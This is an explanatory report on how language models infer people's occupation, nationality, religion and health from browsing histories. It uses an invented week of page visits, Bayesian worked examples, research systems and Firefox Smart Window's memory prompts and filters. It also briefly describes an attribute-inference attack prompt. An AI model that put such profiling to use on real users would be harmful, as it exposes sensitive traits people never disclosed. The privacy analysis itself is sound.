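# What Language Models Infer About People From Their Browsing

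## Disclosed, observed and inferred data

A web browser keeps a history of the pages someone opens. Until recently, this history mainly helped its owner find a page again, and advertisers assembled partial copies by tracking people from site to site. Now language models can also use it to describe the person. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. If given a week of someone's browsing history and asked to describe them, it may write about what they enjoy, what they are about to buy, where they come from and whether they are ill, even if they have told nobody.

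A model's description of a person combines three kinds of information. *Disclosed data* are what a person knowingly states, such as an age typed into a form. *Observed data* record what a person did. An *inferred attribute* is something a system concluded about a person that the person never stated.

A *browsing trace* is the sequence of page addresses, page titles and searches that browsing leaves behind, with the time of each. It is observed data. It does not contain the reason for a visit or the name of the person at the keyboard, and an open page does not prove that anyone read it. Searches also count as observed data, though they are harder to classify. People type them as deliberately as they type their age into a form, but a search is a request for information, not a claim about the searcher.

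### Where the division comes from

In *A Taxonomy of Social Networking Data*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2010) sorts the data that social networks hold into six types. Four consist of things people typed or uploaded: the details you give to open an account, what you post on your own page, what you post on other people's pages, and what others post about you. The other two are behavioural data, which the site collects by recording your habits, and derived data, which it infers from all the other data. Schneier's example of derived data is that if 80 percent of your friends identify themselves as gay, you are likely gay too. A site could make this inference even if you had disclosed nothing about your sexuality, because the evidence comes from your friends.

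Even this careful list misplaces an inference. Under behavioural data, Schneier includes the news articles a person reads "and what that says about your political leanings". Those leanings are a conclusion drawn from the record of articles, so they belong in a different category.

Policy makers took up the classification in a 2014 paper by Martin Abrams, which an OECD expert roundtable discussed in March of that year. He distinguished provided, observed, derived and inferred data. A table in the OECD's *Understanding enhanced access to and sharing of data* gives estimates of how aware people are that each kind of data exists. Awareness is high for provided data, such as registrations and social media posts. For observed data it ranges from medium (website cookies, loyalty cards) to low (how long someone pauses over a pixel on the screen). It is medium to low for derived data, which come from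 simple arithmetic, such as average spending per visit. It is low for all inferred data, such as fraud scores or a predicted risk of disease. Abrams complained that older privacy rules presume that data come mainly from the individual, who is at least partly aware of it, a presumption that fits less well further down the table.

The OECD then merged Abrams's last two categories, derived and inferred data, perhaps because they are hard to tell apart. Abrams classifies a credit score as inferred data, while the OECD gives it as an example of derived data. For browsing, though, the distinction is worth keeping. "Opened nursing pages on four days" can be calculated from the record alone, while "is a nurse" also depends on an assumption about who reads nursing pages, and can be false even if the record is complete and accurate.

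European regulators also settled on three categories. The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's data protection authorities until 2018, listed data that individuals provide directly, data that others observe about them, and derived or inferred data. In its guidelines on profiling, it added that profiling is often invisible to the person and creates new personal data that they never provided. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, gave an example from browsing in the consultation version of its *Guidelines 8/2020 on the targeting of social media users* (2020). In that example, a company produces inferred data when it works out from someone's web browsing that they are likely to want a certain product. In 2010 the Working Party had already contrasted "explicit" profiles, which people fill in themselves when they register, with "predictive"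 profiles, which companies infer from the pages people visit and the advertisements they click.

The word "provided" can mislead in European data protection guidance. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016) cover a person's right to take their data to another service. They count observed data, including search history and the history of website usage, as data "provided by" the person, but exclude the profile that a company builds by analysing that history. In this legal sense, people provide their browsing history simply by browsing, although they do not disclose it in the sense of knowingly stating something. The difference matters whenever a company describes a browsing history as information its users gave it.

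### Extracting facts and drawing conclusions

All these schemes sort data by where they came from. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) sort data by what a model does with them, which suits language models better. They study people's conversations with ChatGPT, not their browsing. In their example, Alice asks a chatbot to help her write a short email requesting sick leave from her manager. She does not describe her role at work, her relationship with the manager, or what is wrong with her. A model can use general information about workplaces to make plausible inferences about all three.

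Monteiro and colleagues split the process into two steps. In *extraction*, the model picks out facts that the user stated. In *inference*, it uses those facts and its general knowledge to draw conclusions that go beyond them. They note that earlier privacy research sometimes used "inference" for both steps. The difference affects how to read test scores, because under the broader usage, a model that merely copies out an age the user mentioned is also counted as inferring it.

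They built a tool, the Reflective Layer, that runs both steps over an exported chat history. The model first writes observations, each with a title, a short text and a link to the source message. It then uses these and related older observations to write hypotheses about the user, each with a confidence score. In their worked example, a woman wants help with a sick-leave note, mentions that she woke up with a fever again, and says she can send a client handoff that night. From these observations, the tool produces the hypotheses that she may feel pressure to work while sick, at 78% confidence, and that she may have an ongoing health problem.

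Monteiro and colleagues also describe the distinction in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They write that the mutual information between what the user wrote and the inferred attribute is low, but that knowledge of the world and of populations makes the attribute recoverable. This is a little loose, because mutual information itself depends on how the two things vary together in a population, and if the attribute is recoverable, the message did carry information about it. But they are right that the message alone is not enough. Someone who knew nothing about sick leave, managers or offices would learn very little about Alice from it.

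The design borrows from an earlier system, general user models, which worked from screenshots, notifications and files. In that system, observations "can be anything, so long as they can be tokenized", meaning cut into the small units of text that a model processes. A browsing trace meets that condition, but it leaves less to extraction and more to inference than a chat does. People in a chat talk about themselves, while a trace records only the pages they opened and when. Extraction can yield "opened a page about extending a work visa on Thursday afternoon" and nothing further. The statement "is extending a work visa" is already an inference, although it looks like the same fact reworded.

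That slip is easy to make and hard to detect afterwards, because the finished sentence doesn't show how it was produced. Monteiro and colleagues use "memory" for the extracted facts an assistant keeps. A wider definition is more useful for browsing, where a *memory* is any short statement about a user that an assistant stores and reuses, whether the user disclosed it or the system inferred it. A *profile* is all the statements a system holds about one person.

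### Interest, intent and characteristic

Inferred attributes can also be divided into *interests* (what someone likes), *intents* (what they are about to do) and *characteristics* (what they are, such as a nurse, a Catholic or a diabetic). The Working Party made a similar distinction when it wrote that profilers predict a person's interests, likely behaviour or ability to perform a task. A working group of the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity non-profit, divided inferred data into interest, intent and personality. It listed clicked links and time spent on a page as typical evidence of interest, site searches and purchases as evidence of intent, and word usage or choice of avatar as evidence of personality. Personality is too narrow a category for browsing data, which may be evidence of occupation, nationality or illness as much as of temperament.

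Monteiro and colleagues use six categories: identity, psychometric traits, interests, behavioural patterns, relationships and goals. This report also uses the term "interests". Goals are close to what it calls intents, and identity, traits and relationships are all characteristics. Behavioural patterns can be either observations or characteristics. For example, "browses at two in the morning" is an observation, from which someone might infer the characteristic "works nights".

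Inferred intents go out of date faster than inferred characteristics. If a model infers that someone plans to fly in December, the flight will have happened or not by January, so the inference soon goes stale or proves false. An inferred characteristic can stay in a profile for years with nothing to test it, and most of the information people would call sensitive is of this kind.

### One invented week

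Suppose that a laptop's browser history holds these five entries. The example is invented.

| Day and time | Page title |
|---|---|
| Monday 15:20 | Nursing licence exam: 100 practice questions |
| Tuesday 09:05 | How to sleep in the daytime when you work nights |
| Thursday 16:40 | Extending your work visa: forms and deadlines |
| Friday 02:15 | Flights to Manila in December |
| Sunday 17:30 | Compare fees for sending money abroad |

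The person disclosed nothing about themselves, such as their job or nationality. The observed data are five page visits, their times, and the fact that all five happened in one browser.

By the fourth line of the table, most readers will have inferred that the person is a nurse from the Philippines who works nights in another country on a temporary visa, is studying for the local licence, will fly home for Christmas and sends money to family. This story includes several intents (sit the exam, extend the visa, take the flight) and more characteristics (occupation, national origin, immigration status, working hours, relatives abroad). Neither Christmas nor a family appears in the table. A bolder reader could also infer the person's religion, since most Filipinos are Catholic, money troubles, since the person is comparing fees, or poor health, since the person has trouble sleeping. EU law protects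 data on religion, health and ethnic origin more strictly than most other personal data, as *special category data*.

Any one of these titles would fit a huge number of people, and the story comes from reading them together. The OECD notes that pieces of data that look anonymous individually can reveal personal information when combined. The Working Party, following the Council of Europe, described profiling in three stages: collecting data, analysing them for correlations, and applying a correlation to an individual. With older profiling, a company had to hold many people's histories before it could learn that visa pages and Manila flights go together. A language model has already learned such associations from its training text, so it can draw the inference from one person's week of browsing.

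### Who else could have left this trace

A recruiter who hires nurses from the Philippines for a hospital could have left the same five entries. The practice questions would be from the exam that candidates must pass, the sleep page for an advice sheet, the visa page for staff already hired, the flight for a recruiting trip, and the transfer fees for a welcome pack. This explanation fits all five about as well as the idea that the user is a nurse, and the recruiter may be a citizen who has never worked a night shift.

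An immigration paralegal is a poorer fit. A paralegal would routinely look up visa extensions and licensing rules for clients, but the flights and transfer fees need another explanation, perhaps a client who wants to travel while an application is pending, or the paralegal's own holiday.

A shared laptop can also produce a false profile. For example, one flatmate might be studying nursing, another working nights in a warehouse, and a third on a work visa with friends in Manila. Nearly every conclusion a model draws from their browsing is true of one of them, but the profile is wrong because it combines them into one person.

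These explanations are not equally likely. Ranking them depends partly on the *base rate*, which is how common an attribute is in the population, and the table does not show base rates. The 02:15 entry slightly favours someone who is awake at night for work, but it also fits a recruiter who cannot sleep.

Similar errors appeared when Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 ChatGPT users what the Reflective Layer had inferred from their own chats. One participant had pasted in a description of a job they were applying for, and the tool recorded a detail from it as a fact about the participant. As with the recruiter, text that someone was using for a practical purpose was mistaken for text about them. The tool attached a different name to another participant because of unrelated content. It recorded a third participant's single request as a lasting habit, much as one evening spent looking at flight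 prices might become "travels to the Philippines". The participants could object to these inferences because the researchers had shown them.

Someone asked about their immigration status on a form can leave the box blank, and at least learns who is asking. Neither the nurse nor the recruiter gets that chance during the week of browsing in the table, and the recruiter may be assigned the wrong nationality in a profile they never see. The EDPB is concerned that inferring interests or characteristics people have not actively disclosed weakens their control over their own data. This raises the question of what changes when a system infers a sensitive fact that nobody disclosed.

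## How a language model reasons from page visits to a person

Readers connect nurses with flights to Manila using facts that aren't in the invented week: many nurses train in the Philippines and work elsewhere, countries usually make foreign nurses pass a local exam, and hospitals need staff at night. A language model learned the same facts in training, so it combines the trace with a rough idea of who tends to open such pages.

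### Doing without labelled examples

Before language models, researchers had to establish these connections separately for each attribute. To predict party preference, they needed people who had told them their party, often thousands of them, along with records of what those people did online. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns which signals tend to go with which label. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2026) cites classifiers that used Facebook Likes, search logs and public Spotify playlists. Each classifier can predict only the attribute it was trained on, so none can identify a "nurse trained abroad" unless someone has collected labels for that attribute.

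Chen and colleagues used no labels. They gave an off-the-shelf model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, more than 435,000 advertisements that Facebook had shown to 891 Australians. The model turned each advertisement into a caption, some categories and a list of brands and places. From the text for each browsing session, it predicted six attributes, including party preference and employment, and wrote a short summary of its reasons. It then predicted the attributes again from all of a person's summaries, read in order. Advertisements differ from page visits because Facebook's systems have already chosen them to suit the person. But page titles are already text, so a browsing history would not need to be converted first.

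The instructions can be very short. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reproduces a prompt that casts the model as an expert investigator in a guessing game and includes one person's Reddit comments. The model is told to reason step by step and make three guesses at an attribute. Changing a word or two adapts the prompt to a different attribute.

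A classifier trained on labeled data has an advantage over a language model because its weights come from data on real people, including those who opened a page but lacked the attribute. A language model infers who reads visa pages from what people have written about visas, and people probably write more about typical readers than about paralegals who open those pages for work.

Trained models also remain strong when a person's own habits are the best guide to what they will do next. *Behavioral Fingerprinting and Navigation Prediction in Web Browsing* (Elsaghbini, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) used nine million visits that about 2,100 people made in October 2018 to predict which site each person would open next. A model that combined long-run habits with the last ten sites was right 79.4% of the time. Adding a language model's description of the person's habits raised this to 80.2%, a difference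 that could be due to chance. Letting a language model reorder the candidate sites also added less than a percentage point. General knowledge about people adds little when predicting whether someone will go back to their usual news site. It matters more for questions that can't be answered by assuming the person will repeat past visits, such as what they do for a living.

### The invented week as a calculation

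Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence

The likelihood ratio of a page is how many times as likely a person with the attribute is to open it as a person without the attribute. A ratio of 1 means a visit to the page is no evidence for or against the attribute.

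The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Among the people who might own the laptop, there is one nurse trained abroad for every 500 others, so the base rate gives starting odds of 1 to 500. The likelihood ratios are 60 for the nursing exam page, 4 for the page on daytime sleep, 8 for the visa page and 5 for the Manila flights. Their product is 9,600, which raises the odds that the owner is a nurse trained abroad to 9,600 to 500, or 19.2 to 1. That is a probability of about 95%.

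| Page | Ratio, if the pages are independent | Probability so far | Ratio, if the last two overlap with the rest | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.2% | – | 0.2% |
| Nursing exam | 60 | 11% | 60 | 11% |
| Daytime sleep | 4 | 32% | 4 | 32% |
| Work visa | 8 | 79% | 2 | 49% |
| Flights to Manila | 5 | 95% | 2 | 66% |

Someone who opens the exam page is only 11% likely to be a foreign-trained nurse, because there are so many other people that even the small share of them who open it outnumber the nurses who do.

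Multiplying the ratios to get 95% assumes that the pages are independent once you know whether the person is a foreign-trained nurse, and here they are not. The other people who open nursing exam pages include recruiters and paralegals, who also open visa pages and look up flights to Manila. The last two pages therefore do much less to separate the nurse from these other visitors than from the general public. If each of the two pages doubles the odds, the result is 1.92 to 1, or 66%.

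With the same four pages, the chance of error has gone from one in twenty to one in three. Treating pages as independent also causes a larger error as the trace gets longer. If the fifth page, on the cost of sending money abroad, is given a likelihood ratio of 5 and treated as independent too, the 95% becomes 99%, although the recruiter's welcome pack would account for that page as well.

The base rate matters just as much. Near a hospital that recruits abroad, the starting odds might be 1 to 50, which raises the result of the cautious calculation from 66% back to 95%. In a town where the odds are 1 to 5,000, the result falls to 16%. A model given only page titles has to guess which kind of place the laptop is in.

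### Counting one clue several times

A language model does not carry out this sum unless someone tells it to. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) infer personas from shopping sessions in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*. They note that an exact calculation over every possible statement about a person is intractable, so they use a language model to approximate it without writing down any likelihoods. Because the likelihoods are never explicit, testing is needed to find out whether the model discounts overlapping clues.

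*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, illustrates the error of treating related evidence as independent with Wittgenstein's story of a man who doubts a newspaper report and buys a second copy of the same newspaper to check it. Two newspapers that relied on the same wire report would be better evidence than two copies of one, but weaker than two separate investigations. Pages someone visits for the same errand are usually like the two newspapers, because each adds some evidence, but less than it would if the visits were unrelated.

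*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives a formula for the discount. If *k* clues have normally distributed errors with correlation *ρ*, they are worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent clues. Five clues with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.67, and no number of them is worth more than 2. Page visits are not measurements with normal errors, so the formula gives only the general pattern. A model may learn little more from twenty pages about visas than from three.

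An obvious remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this on 2,976 artificial puzzles, each with a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that gave three reports apiece. When the reports from one source were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases. Their answers moved away from the correct probability by almost exactly the amount the rule itself would cause, which suggests that their answers without the instruction had been close to perfect. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse with the instruction when reports were independent and better when they were copies. The puzzles also told the models how strongly the reports depended on each other, which nobody can tell a model about a week of browsing.

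How evidence is split into records also affects what a model infers. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on six public models, in which splitting the same content into separate records shifted the results by 10 to 33 percentage points. In a browser history, one evening spent on a single visa form can leave a dozen entries, each with its own line and time, so the raw list presents one errand to a model as a dozen pieces of evidence.

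People also make this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites several empirical studies of it. So a person who checks the profile may well be as confident in it as the model was.

### Intents depend on order

The five rows of the invented week would support "nurse" just as strongly in any order, but order matters when inferring intent. Someone who looks at flights and then opens a page about cancelling a booking has probably given up the trip, while someone who visits those pages in the reverse order is probably rebooking. The latest page is the strongest evidence of intent, and a month later the whole sequence may be irrelevant.

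A system that stores both kinds of statement therefore needs a way to make the intents expire. The best-documented design for this also shows how a system can build a profile gradually.

### General user models

The Reflective Layer's design comes from the system that Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues built in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025). They did not test the system on browsing histories, but the same steps would apply there.

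When the user types or clicks, the system first captures the screen, and a model that can read images turns the capture into text. A filter then blocks information that the user would probably not want recorded, such as a bank password.

The language model next proposes statements about the user, called propositions. For each one, it writes a rationale, then the proposition, then a confidence score from 1 to 10. In the researchers' example, the user switches between a video of an ice cream recipe and a half-written paper, and the model proposes that the user "periodically views ice cream recipes while writing". A wedding invitation on the screen supports "is invited to friend's wedding" at full confidence, but "needs to buy or rent a suit" at only 0.4, because the second is speculation. The researchers instruct the model to be conservative, since the user may have only glanced at an application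 on the screen.

Each proposition also gets a decay score, which separates passing states from lasting ones. When the system searches its store, it multiplies a proposition's relevance by e^(−2 × decay × age in days). With a decay of 0.1, a week-old proposition keeps about a quarter of its relevance, and with 0.4 it keeps less than one percent. The paper is inconsistent about the scale, because a higher score means faster decay in this formula, but in one passage a score of 1.0 marks a proposition that lasts. Decay affects only how easily the system finds a proposition, so "Is flying to Manila in December" could still be in the store the following June with the same confidence score.

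In the retrieval step, the system looks for older propositions related to the new one, first by keyword and then by having the model label each pair as identical, similar or unrelated. In the invented week, this step would compare a proposition from Thursday's visa page with one from Monday's exam questions.

The last step is revision, in which the model reads the old and new propositions with the observations behind them and rewrites them as one. In the paper's example, the old proposition is that the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing, and the new one is that the user sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. Each has a confidence of 6. The revised version is "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10, the top of the scale. If each clue alone would move an even guess to 60%, two fully independent clues would move it to only 69%. These two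 clues are plainly related, and the revised proposition claims more than either original. This is only an example, but nothing in the design prevents such a jump, because the model sets the new score itself.

### Testing the confidence scores

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the statements to which it gives 0.7 are true. Shaikh and colleagues tested this by having 18 people run the system on their last 200 emails and mark a sample of its propositions as true or false. The participants judged 76% of them true, including every one with a confidence of 10. The Brier score measures the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17. A version without retrieval was right about as often but scored 0.36, so retrieval improved calibration far more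 than accuracy.

A score of 0.17 is only slightly better than the 0.18 that a system would have scored by assigning 76% confidence to every proposition. Many of the propositions were also easy to get right, such as that a participant values their privacy.

In a second study, five people ran the system on their screens for five days. They judged 79% of a sample of its propositions true, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. The researchers describe the system as calibrated here too, which is hard to reconcile with that score. They attribute the error to underconfidence, meaning the system gave low scores to statements that turned out to be true. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence for an assistant deciding whether to act. It is less reassuring for privacy, since a low score on a sensitive statement does not mean the statement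 is likely to be false.

### Predicting the next action

Several systems from 2026 try to predict what a person will do next. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) used a month of phone screenshots from 20 people. A model turned the screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions. The paper's system, LongNAP, reads a person's last 16 actions, writes a note on what the person seems to be doing, and uses that note to search its earlier notes on the same person. It then revises its reasoning and predicts the next eight actions, roughly the next two minutes of activity.

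The training method suits intents especially well because researchers can wait to see what the person does. Another model then scores the prediction against the person's actions from 0 to 1, and that score is the reward. Researchers can't check characteristics this way, because waiting doesn't show whether someone is Catholic.

LongNAP's average score was 0.38, against 0.27 for the best system that relied on prompting alone. About 17% of its predictions scored at least 0.5, the level at which the predicted and actual actions mostly match, as did 26% of its most confident predictions. When the researchers shuffled the training data for five of the users, the average fell from 0.38 to 0.34, which supports the idea that order matters. But two of the five were unaffected, perhaps because some people do much the same things every day.

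*Act2Intention* (2026) collects 72,511 intentions and the actions that go with them across 52 phone apps, and *NextMe-800* (2026) tests predictions from months of first-person video. The shopping study by Chen and colleagues is closer to browsing. They had Claude Opus 4.6 predict shoppers' exact next actions in real Amazon sessions from an existing dataset, OPeRA. The model was right 19.1% of the time with no description of the shopper, 25.7% with a persona inferred from the shopper's browsing, and 17.1% with a persona based on interviews and questionnaires. The researchers caution that the inferred personas describe specific episodes, a format that suits this task, so the result does not show that browsing reveals more about a person than an interview does.

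### Where the reasoning goes wrong

A model can rely on a stereotype instead of evidence about the person. Chen and colleagues also compared a model's personality estimates with the test results of 46 shoppers, on five traits scored from 1 to 5. When the model estimated the traits directly from one inferred persona, it was off by 0.945 points on average, compared with 0.836 for giving every shopper the published population average. The researchers call this reliance on stereotypes "persona bias" and give the example of a model that assumes every careful shopper is an anxious introvert.

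The remedy was to have the model write seven competing personas for the same behaviour, average their scores, and move the result towards the population average where evidence was thin. This reduced the error to 0.762, in effect by restoring the base rate that was lost when the model wrote a single persona. But it did little to tell one shopper from another. The average correlation between estimated and real traits was 0.10, with a margin of error that includes zero.

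The same slip could occur with religion in the invented week. Suppose that a model is 70% sure the person is Filipino and that 80% of Filipinos are Catholic. These figures give a 56% chance that the person is Catholic, plus a little for the chance that they are Catholic but not Filipino. No page in the trace concerns religion. If the profile then records "Catholic", it presents a guess based on nationality as a fact about the laptop's owner.

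Bayes' rule as applied above also assumes that one person opened all the pages. On the flatmates' shared laptop, multiplying the ratio for the exam page by the ratio for the sleep page combines evidence about two people, and each extra page raises the probability the model assigns to a person who does not exist. Software might be able to separate the users. Elsaghbini and colleagues matched short bursts of browsing to the right person among 2,140 with up to 89.8% accuracy. But their models had already been given labelled sessions from each person, which nobody has for the flatmates, and also used demographic data. The researchers describe the figure as an upper bound.

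Research is even harder to distinguish from personal interest, because the recruiter may visit the same pages as the nurse. More data can make the inference worse, since people whose work concerns a subject often read more about it than the people it affects. A recruiter may open licensing pages every week for years, while the nurse needs them for a few months. Chen and colleagues point out that clicks often reflect exploration or comparison, and their system reconstructs the options on the page so that the model's input includes those the shopper passed over. This helps with someone comparing bicycle lights but not with the recruiter, who chose the nursing page deliberately.

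Sometimes the user did not choose the material. In the email study of general user models, one participant found a fairly high-confidence proposition that came from a phishing email. The system had treated the scammer's topic as one of the participant's interests.

### Reasons written by the model

Most of these systems produce a rationale along with the answer, but the rationale is not a reliable check for the errors above. It is more text from the same model and may not show what determined the answer. A model might cite the exam questions and the flights when its answer depended on a detail it didn't mention, such as a name in an account page's title.

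The rationale can still affect the model's later output. When Shaikh and colleagues removed the written reasoning from LongNAP, its score fell from 0.38 to 0.30, though they leave open whether the reasoning is faithful or accurate. In the advertising study, the model based its final guess about a person only on the session summaries, so a mistaken reason in one session could enter the profile without the model rechecking the advertisements.

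A more direct check is to remove a page and run the model again. If the model still infers "nurse trained abroad" without the visa page, with the same confidence and a fluent new explanation, the visa page had little influence on the inference, despite its role in the first explanation.

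## How Firefox turns browsing history into memories

Shaikh and colleagues built their general user model as a research prototype. Mozilla's Firefox browser now offers a similar system to the public. The system is part of Smart Window, an optional mode in which an AI assistant answers questions, finds pages the person has already visited and uses memories to personalize its replies. A language model writes these memories from the person's browsing history and chats. In August 2026, Smart Window was still in beta and available only in English in the United States and Canada, according to Mozilla's *Smart Window*.

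Firefox's code is public, so anyone can trace how it turns page titles into statements about a person. Mozilla changed this process several times during 2026. The first design was still in place on 29 April, according to a Mozilla directory listing from that date, and by June a new design had replaced much of it. The prompts can change faster than the code. According to Mozilla's *AI Window Prompts*, Firefox picks each prompt at run time from a separate collection, based on the model in use, so the live wording may differ from the copies in the code.

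### Which pages reach the model

On first use, Firefox collects up to 60 days of history or 3,000 visits, whichever limit it reaches first. This can include pages the person opened in ordinary windows before trying Smart Window, but not pages from private windows. For each visit, Firefox takes the address, title, site and time, but does not read the page itself.

In Mozilla's code of March 2026, Firefox then drops any visit whose title contains a word on a block list. It also drops visits whose title or address contains a sensitive keyword or an identifier, such as a card number, email address or social security number. It does this on the person's own computer, so the dropped records never reach Mozilla's server. However, a word list that included "cancer" would also drop horoscopes for that star sign, and because Firefox loads the English block list, a page title in Tagalog about an illness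 could pass that check.

Firefox groups the remaining visits into sessions. A new session starts after a gap of more than 15 minutes, or once the current one has run for two hours. Firefox also labels a visit as a search if its address belongs to one of nine search engines and looks like a results page. A search inside a shop's website counts as an ordinary page.

Next comes the ranking. Firefox already gives every page a score called frecency, which combines how frequently and how recently someone has visited it. The ranking starts from the page's percentile on that score, so a page at 80 scores at least as high as 80% of the pages in the sample. The documented formula is:

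rank = percentile × (all sessions ÷ sessions containing the title) × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^(age in days ÷ 14))

The second term raises the score for rarity. The third is a time decay with a half-life of 14 days, but it never reduces a score by more than half. This table uses invented figures for someone whose history contains 40 sessions.

| Page | Percentile | Sessions containing it | Last seen | Rank |
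|---|---|---|---|---|
| News front page | 100 | 40 | Today | 100 |
| Flights to Manila | 80 | 4 | 14 days ago | 600 |
| Work visa forms | 30 | 1 | 28 days ago | 750 |

The visa page, opened once, a month ago, outranks a news page the person reads in every session. Search engines also give rare words more weight, because a word that occurs in few documents is a better clue to what those documents are about. But they usually take the logarithm of the ratio, which keeps rare words from dominating the score. Firefox uses the raw ratio, so with 40 sessions the rarity term can multiply a score by up to 40.

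This makes sense for personalisation, since a front page that someone opens daily reveals little about what they need this week. It also favours the pages people are most likely to consider private. Most people look up a diagnosis, a divorce lawyer or a visa form only occasionally, so those pages rank near the top. The filters therefore have more private pages to catch than if Firefox ranked pages by how often people opened them.

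The intended time decay appears to have almost no effect in the March code. The ranking function divides times by a thousand to convert them to seconds, but they are already in seconds, so an age of 14 days becomes about 20 minutes. The code that should record when each session took place also produces empty values, which Firefox replaces with the current time, so every title counts as just seen. By this reading, the Manila page would score 800 instead of 600, and the visa page 1,200 instead of 750. Recency still has some influence through frecency. Mozilla has since expanded this file by about half and may have corrected these errors.

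On its first run, Firefox uses ranking to reduce up to 3,000 visits to 100 titles, and adds the searches from ten sessions. On later runs, in the April 2026 code, it reads at most 500 visits made since the previous run and keeps 60 titles.

According to Mozilla's *Memories in Smart Window*, a help page from May 2026, a later run starts after 30 new pages, ten new chat messages, or at least ten visits within 60 days together with a noticeable change in browsing. The April design included a component that detected such changes by measuring how far a session departed from the person's earlier habits. It would pick up a sudden series of visits to visa pages, for example, so the profile was most likely to grow when something in the person's life had changed.

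### The prompt

Firefox sends the ranked list to a Mozilla server, where a language model turns it into memories. Mozilla says it keeps none of this data after processing. In the April code, Firefox gives the model the history as two tables, one of page titles and one of searches, with an importance score for each entry. Firefox also ranks the websites, but it leaves that ranking out of the prompt and adds the site's name to each page title instead.

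The tables contain no dates or times. In the invented week, the model would have no record that someone looked at flights at 02:15, and it could infer night work only from the title of Tuesday's page. The model also doesn't receive the order of the visits, which matters a lot for intents.

In the prompt of March 2026, Mozilla defines a memory as a short, concise statement about the user's interests or behaviours, and gives examples such as "Compares white jeans under $80 at Target". The main rules on evidence are these:

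- Every memory needs at least three supporting records, and the records must be similar.
- The model must copy its evidence word for word from the records.
- It may use each record for only one memory.
- It should not imagine actions. "Plans" or "looked for" is better than "booked" or "bought", unless the record is explicit.

Mozilla added the first rule in March. In the January prompt, it asked for one to four pieces of evidence per memory but also told the model to rely on patterns, not single instances. A model with only one record could hardly follow both instructions. Under that prompt, the single page about flights might have been enough for "Plans December trip to Manila". Under the March rule, the invented week should produce no memories, because its five pages cover five different subjects.

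The fourth rule keeps memories close to the observed data. For example, "compares fees for sending money abroad" summarizes page visits, while "sends money to family" goes well beyond them. The model still has to infer something under this rule, but it infers less, which leaves less room for error.

Mozilla relies on the model to follow these rules. The April code checks the length of each memory and forces its score into the range from 1 to 5, but does not compare the quoted evidence with the records that Firefox sent. The prompt also works against the rules by asking for as many memories as possible, once at the beginning and again, in capital letters, at the end.

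The scoring rules put a rank on different kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Usual score, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Recent browsing history | At most 1 |
| Searches | Up to 2 |
| Several sources together | 2 to 3 |
| Recent chat | 4 |
| An explicit statement by the user | 5 |

Mozilla's scale therefore gives much more weight to what people disclose than to what Firefox infers from their browsing. A single sentence typed into the chat can score 4, while even twenty pages about visas score no more than 1. The cap on browsing is a crude but sensible way to limit double counting.

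A single search could still exceed the cap, because Firefox lists a search-results page among the searches and can also list it among the page titles. The model could then mistake the one search for corroboration from two sources, which scores 2 or 3.

The ranking also mattered less in practice than it seems to. The April code gives the model titles, searches and chat messages, but no separate list of explicit user statements, so the highest-scoring category had no records of its own. The score did not affect which memories the assistant used, because Firefox chose up to five whose meaning was similar enough to that of the user's message. Mozilla's March prompt for the assistant describes the memories as a list of texts with identification numbers. If the list held nothing more, it did not show whether a memory was a guess from three page titles or something the user had said.

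### Duplicates and the second filter

In the April design, two more steps followed before Firefox stored anything, and each was another request to a language model.

The first removed duplicates. The model received the new memories and all the existing ones, grouped those that expressed the same general idea, and kept one from each group, always choosing an existing memory over a new one. This can leave intents out of date. If Firefox already holds "Plans December flights to Manila" and the new memory is "Looks up refunds for Manila flights", a model might treat the two as the same idea and keep the plan the person has just abandoned. Because this step needed the full list, every run also sent all the stored memories back to the server, even though they were permanently stored on the user's computer.

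The second was a sensitivity filter. Mozilla instructs the model to remove statements about health, personal finance, legal matters (including immigration status and visas), politics, religion, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation, along with addresses and identity numbers. The prompt includes ten examples of sensitive statements, such as "Tracks mortgage refinance rates" and "Research about ethnicity demographics in a city".

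The second example shows that the filter works by topic. Research into a city's population reveals nothing about the researcher's own ethnicity, yet Mozilla wants the statement removed. A memory about visas is also removed whether the nurse or the recruiter opened the page, so the model does not need to determine which of them did. It usually cannot tell.

The filter also fails safely. If the model returns output Firefox cannot read, Firefox saves no new memories from that batch. If the model rewords a memory while checking it, Firefox drops the memory because the text no longer matches the original.

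But the second filter runs only after the model has written a memory. The system prompt for the first step already includes an instruction to exclude sensitive activities, so a visa memory reaches the filter only when the model fails to follow that instruction. The filter controls what Firefox stores, but it does not stop a model on a server from drawing the conclusion.

The filter also checks only part of what Firefox stores. With each memory, the model writes one or two sentences of reasoning that refer to the evidence. The filter receives only the short memory statements, but Firefox saves the reasoning too and also uses it to find memories that match a message. An innocuous memory such as "Plans December flights to Manila" could be stored with reasoning that mentions the user's work abroad.

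### Harmless statements that add up

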